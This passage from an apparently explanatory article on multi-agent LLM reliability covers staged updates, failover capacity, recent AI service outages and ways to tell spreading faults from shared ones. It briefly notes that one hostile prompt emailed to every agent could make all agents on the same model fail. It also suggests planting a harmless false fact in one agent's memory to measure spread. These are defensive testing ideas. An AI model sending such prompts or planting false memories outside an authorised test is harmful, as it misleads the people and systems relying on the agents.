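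OpenAI had similar trouble on 14 July 2026, when a change to its routing settings sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity and some people could not use ChatGPT on the web for about 40 minutes. In response, OpenAI plans to limit how much traffic can move at once during a staged change (OpenAI, 2026). Even routine work can need staging. On 4 March, a scheduling system ran a large batch of waiting infrastructure jobs at once, which temporarily reduced the capacity available to several models (OpenAI, 2026).

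A company also needs a reliable way to keep a withdrawn update from being installed again. On 25 July, an incompatible configuration disrupted ChatGPT, the developer platform and Codex together. Engineers restored the old configuration in under an hour, but a bug had kept their block on the bad one from working properly, and an automated system installed it again. OpenAI (2026) now plans longer testing and monitoring before such a change reaches all users.

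Keeping a few agents on an older version extends the same protection beyond the trial. If an update contains a rare defect, the older agents can keep working when the defect appears. They don't protect against defects that both versions contain, and they lack any security fixes in the new one. Mixed versions can also be incompatible. In the 25 July outage, the new configuration did not work with the version of an internal service already in use.

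In the ten-agent example, if updates cause half of the shared faults, and staging or older versions prevent nine in ten of those from striking all ten agents, the chance of total failure falls from 0.2% to 0.11% a month. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from old defects and shared inputs.

Separate inputs can keep a defect shared by all ten agents from making all ten fail. The company could give each agent its own suppliers, so that a strange invoice reaches only one agent. This works well against accidents but poorly against an attacker, who can send the same email to every address. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one hostile prompt could make all the agents that run on the same model fail in the same way.

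Giving each agent its own documents does not help if the documents all come from the same faulty source. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that copies of the last agent in a chain cannot correct an error that every copy receives from an earlier agent. If the inbox agent puts the wrong amount on the list, ten payments agents that read the list correctly will all get the wrong amount.

### A fallback of a different kind

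The best fallback for a failed model may be something much simpler, such as a small program that pays only invoices that exactly match a purchase order and queues the rest for an employee. It would handle less work than the agents, but it would not share their reading errors. Tauschek likewise recommends deciding in advance which work can wait, which can go to a smaller model and which needs a manual process.

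Companies often back up an AI model with a close copy of it. On Agentforce, its platform for AI agents, Salesforce sends all traffic to the equivalent model on Microsoft's Azure service if at least 40% of requests to OpenAI fail within 60 seconds. This protects customers when OpenAI's service is down. It helps little when the model gives bad answers, because a wrong answer does not count as a failed request, and the equivalent model would probably give bad answers too.

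Moving work to the surviving service can overload it, just as losing one bleed channel can overheat the other. If two equal services each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other must carry 120%. For n equal services to handle the loss of any one, each must normally run at no more than (n − 1)/n of its capacity, which is 50% for two and 75% for four. Most of the cost of a substitute is therefore capacity that sits idle when nothing has failed.

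OpenAI had this problem on 19 July 2026. One copy of a regional database became unavailable during maintenance by a cloud provider, and the region's remaining capacity could not handle the full load. According to OpenAI (2026), the failing requests made cached data less useful, which increased the load on other services. Automatic failover moved too little traffic away, so protective controls began rejecting requests. Recovery began more than half an hour after the trouble started, and only when engineers moved traffic to other regions by hand. OpenAI then planned to test whether its services could survive the loss of a database copy.

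Borrowing capacity has risks too. On 10 February, demand exceeded the capacity of one group of machines serving GPT-5.2 to paying customers, which had less to spare than expected after an earlier reallocation. OpenAI moved capacity between service tiers to relieve the shortage, but some incompatible settings caused a few more errors and briefly affected ChatGPT Go, a different subscription.

On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but all three failing at once is unusual. According to Tauschek's timeline, Anthropic began investigating errors at 9:26 a.m. Eastern time, Grok's problems began at 9:30, and ChatGPT's began at 10:43.

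Tauschek considers it possible that users leaving the first two services overwhelmed the third, but has no direct evidence for this. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error for its first period of trouble. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". This suggests some shared infrastructure, but no public information confirmed a common cause for the three outages. Whatever the cause, a company that had paid for all three services would have lost them together.

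Failover can also make an agent repeat work. If the payments agent stops after sending a payment but before recording it, its replacement may send the payment again. Ordinary software attaches a key to each request so that the receiver can ignore duplicates. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* explains that this may not work for agents, because the model writes the request afresh and a key based on its wording may not match. Basing the key on the supplier and invoice number would be safer.

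The company can reduce all these problems by moving less work to the surviving service. It could send only urgent invoices there, leave the rest in a queue and limit automatic retries, as an A320 crew switches off a pack to protect the remaining bleed channel.

### How to tell spread from a shared fault

To find out whether spreading failures or shared faults are the bigger problem in a deployment, the company needs to know how often one agent fails alone, how often that failure reaches others, and how often agents fail together with no path between them. In the ten-agent example, these are 1%, 0.5 and 0.2%. Closing paths is the better investment as long as 10 × 0.01 × 0.5, which is 0.05, is larger than 0.002. Once the paths are closed, the company should spend on staging, separate inputs or a different fallback.

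The logs have to record each agent's inputs, model version, messages and actions, with the times. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identity for every running copy, because a log that names only the model cannot show which copy acted first. The order of events is useful, but a delay between two failures does not prove that a fault spread from one to the other. Frozen sensors disabled the two bleed channels of one aircraft 26 minutes apart, although nothing had passed between them.

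Labels that attribute a failure to a single agent can hide a shared cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes a scan of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the directing agent, and the surrounding software issued a final answer that no agent had written. The published labels attribute the failure to a different agent in 21 of those 26 runs. An engineer relying on those labels might try to improve several agents when one filter was stopping the runs.

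Waiting for shared faults to occur takes too long. At 0.2% a month, the company would see one about every 42 years, and two years without one would still be consistent with a rate as high as 12% a month. Controlled tests are much faster. Engineers can take an input that made one agent fail and give it to each of the others with all messages blocked. The agents that also fail have the same weakness. To measure spread, the engineers can plant a harmless false statement in one agent's memory, such as a wrong office telephone number, and count how many others repeat it. If the paths between agents are closed, none should repeat it, but failures on shared inputs will be as common as before.
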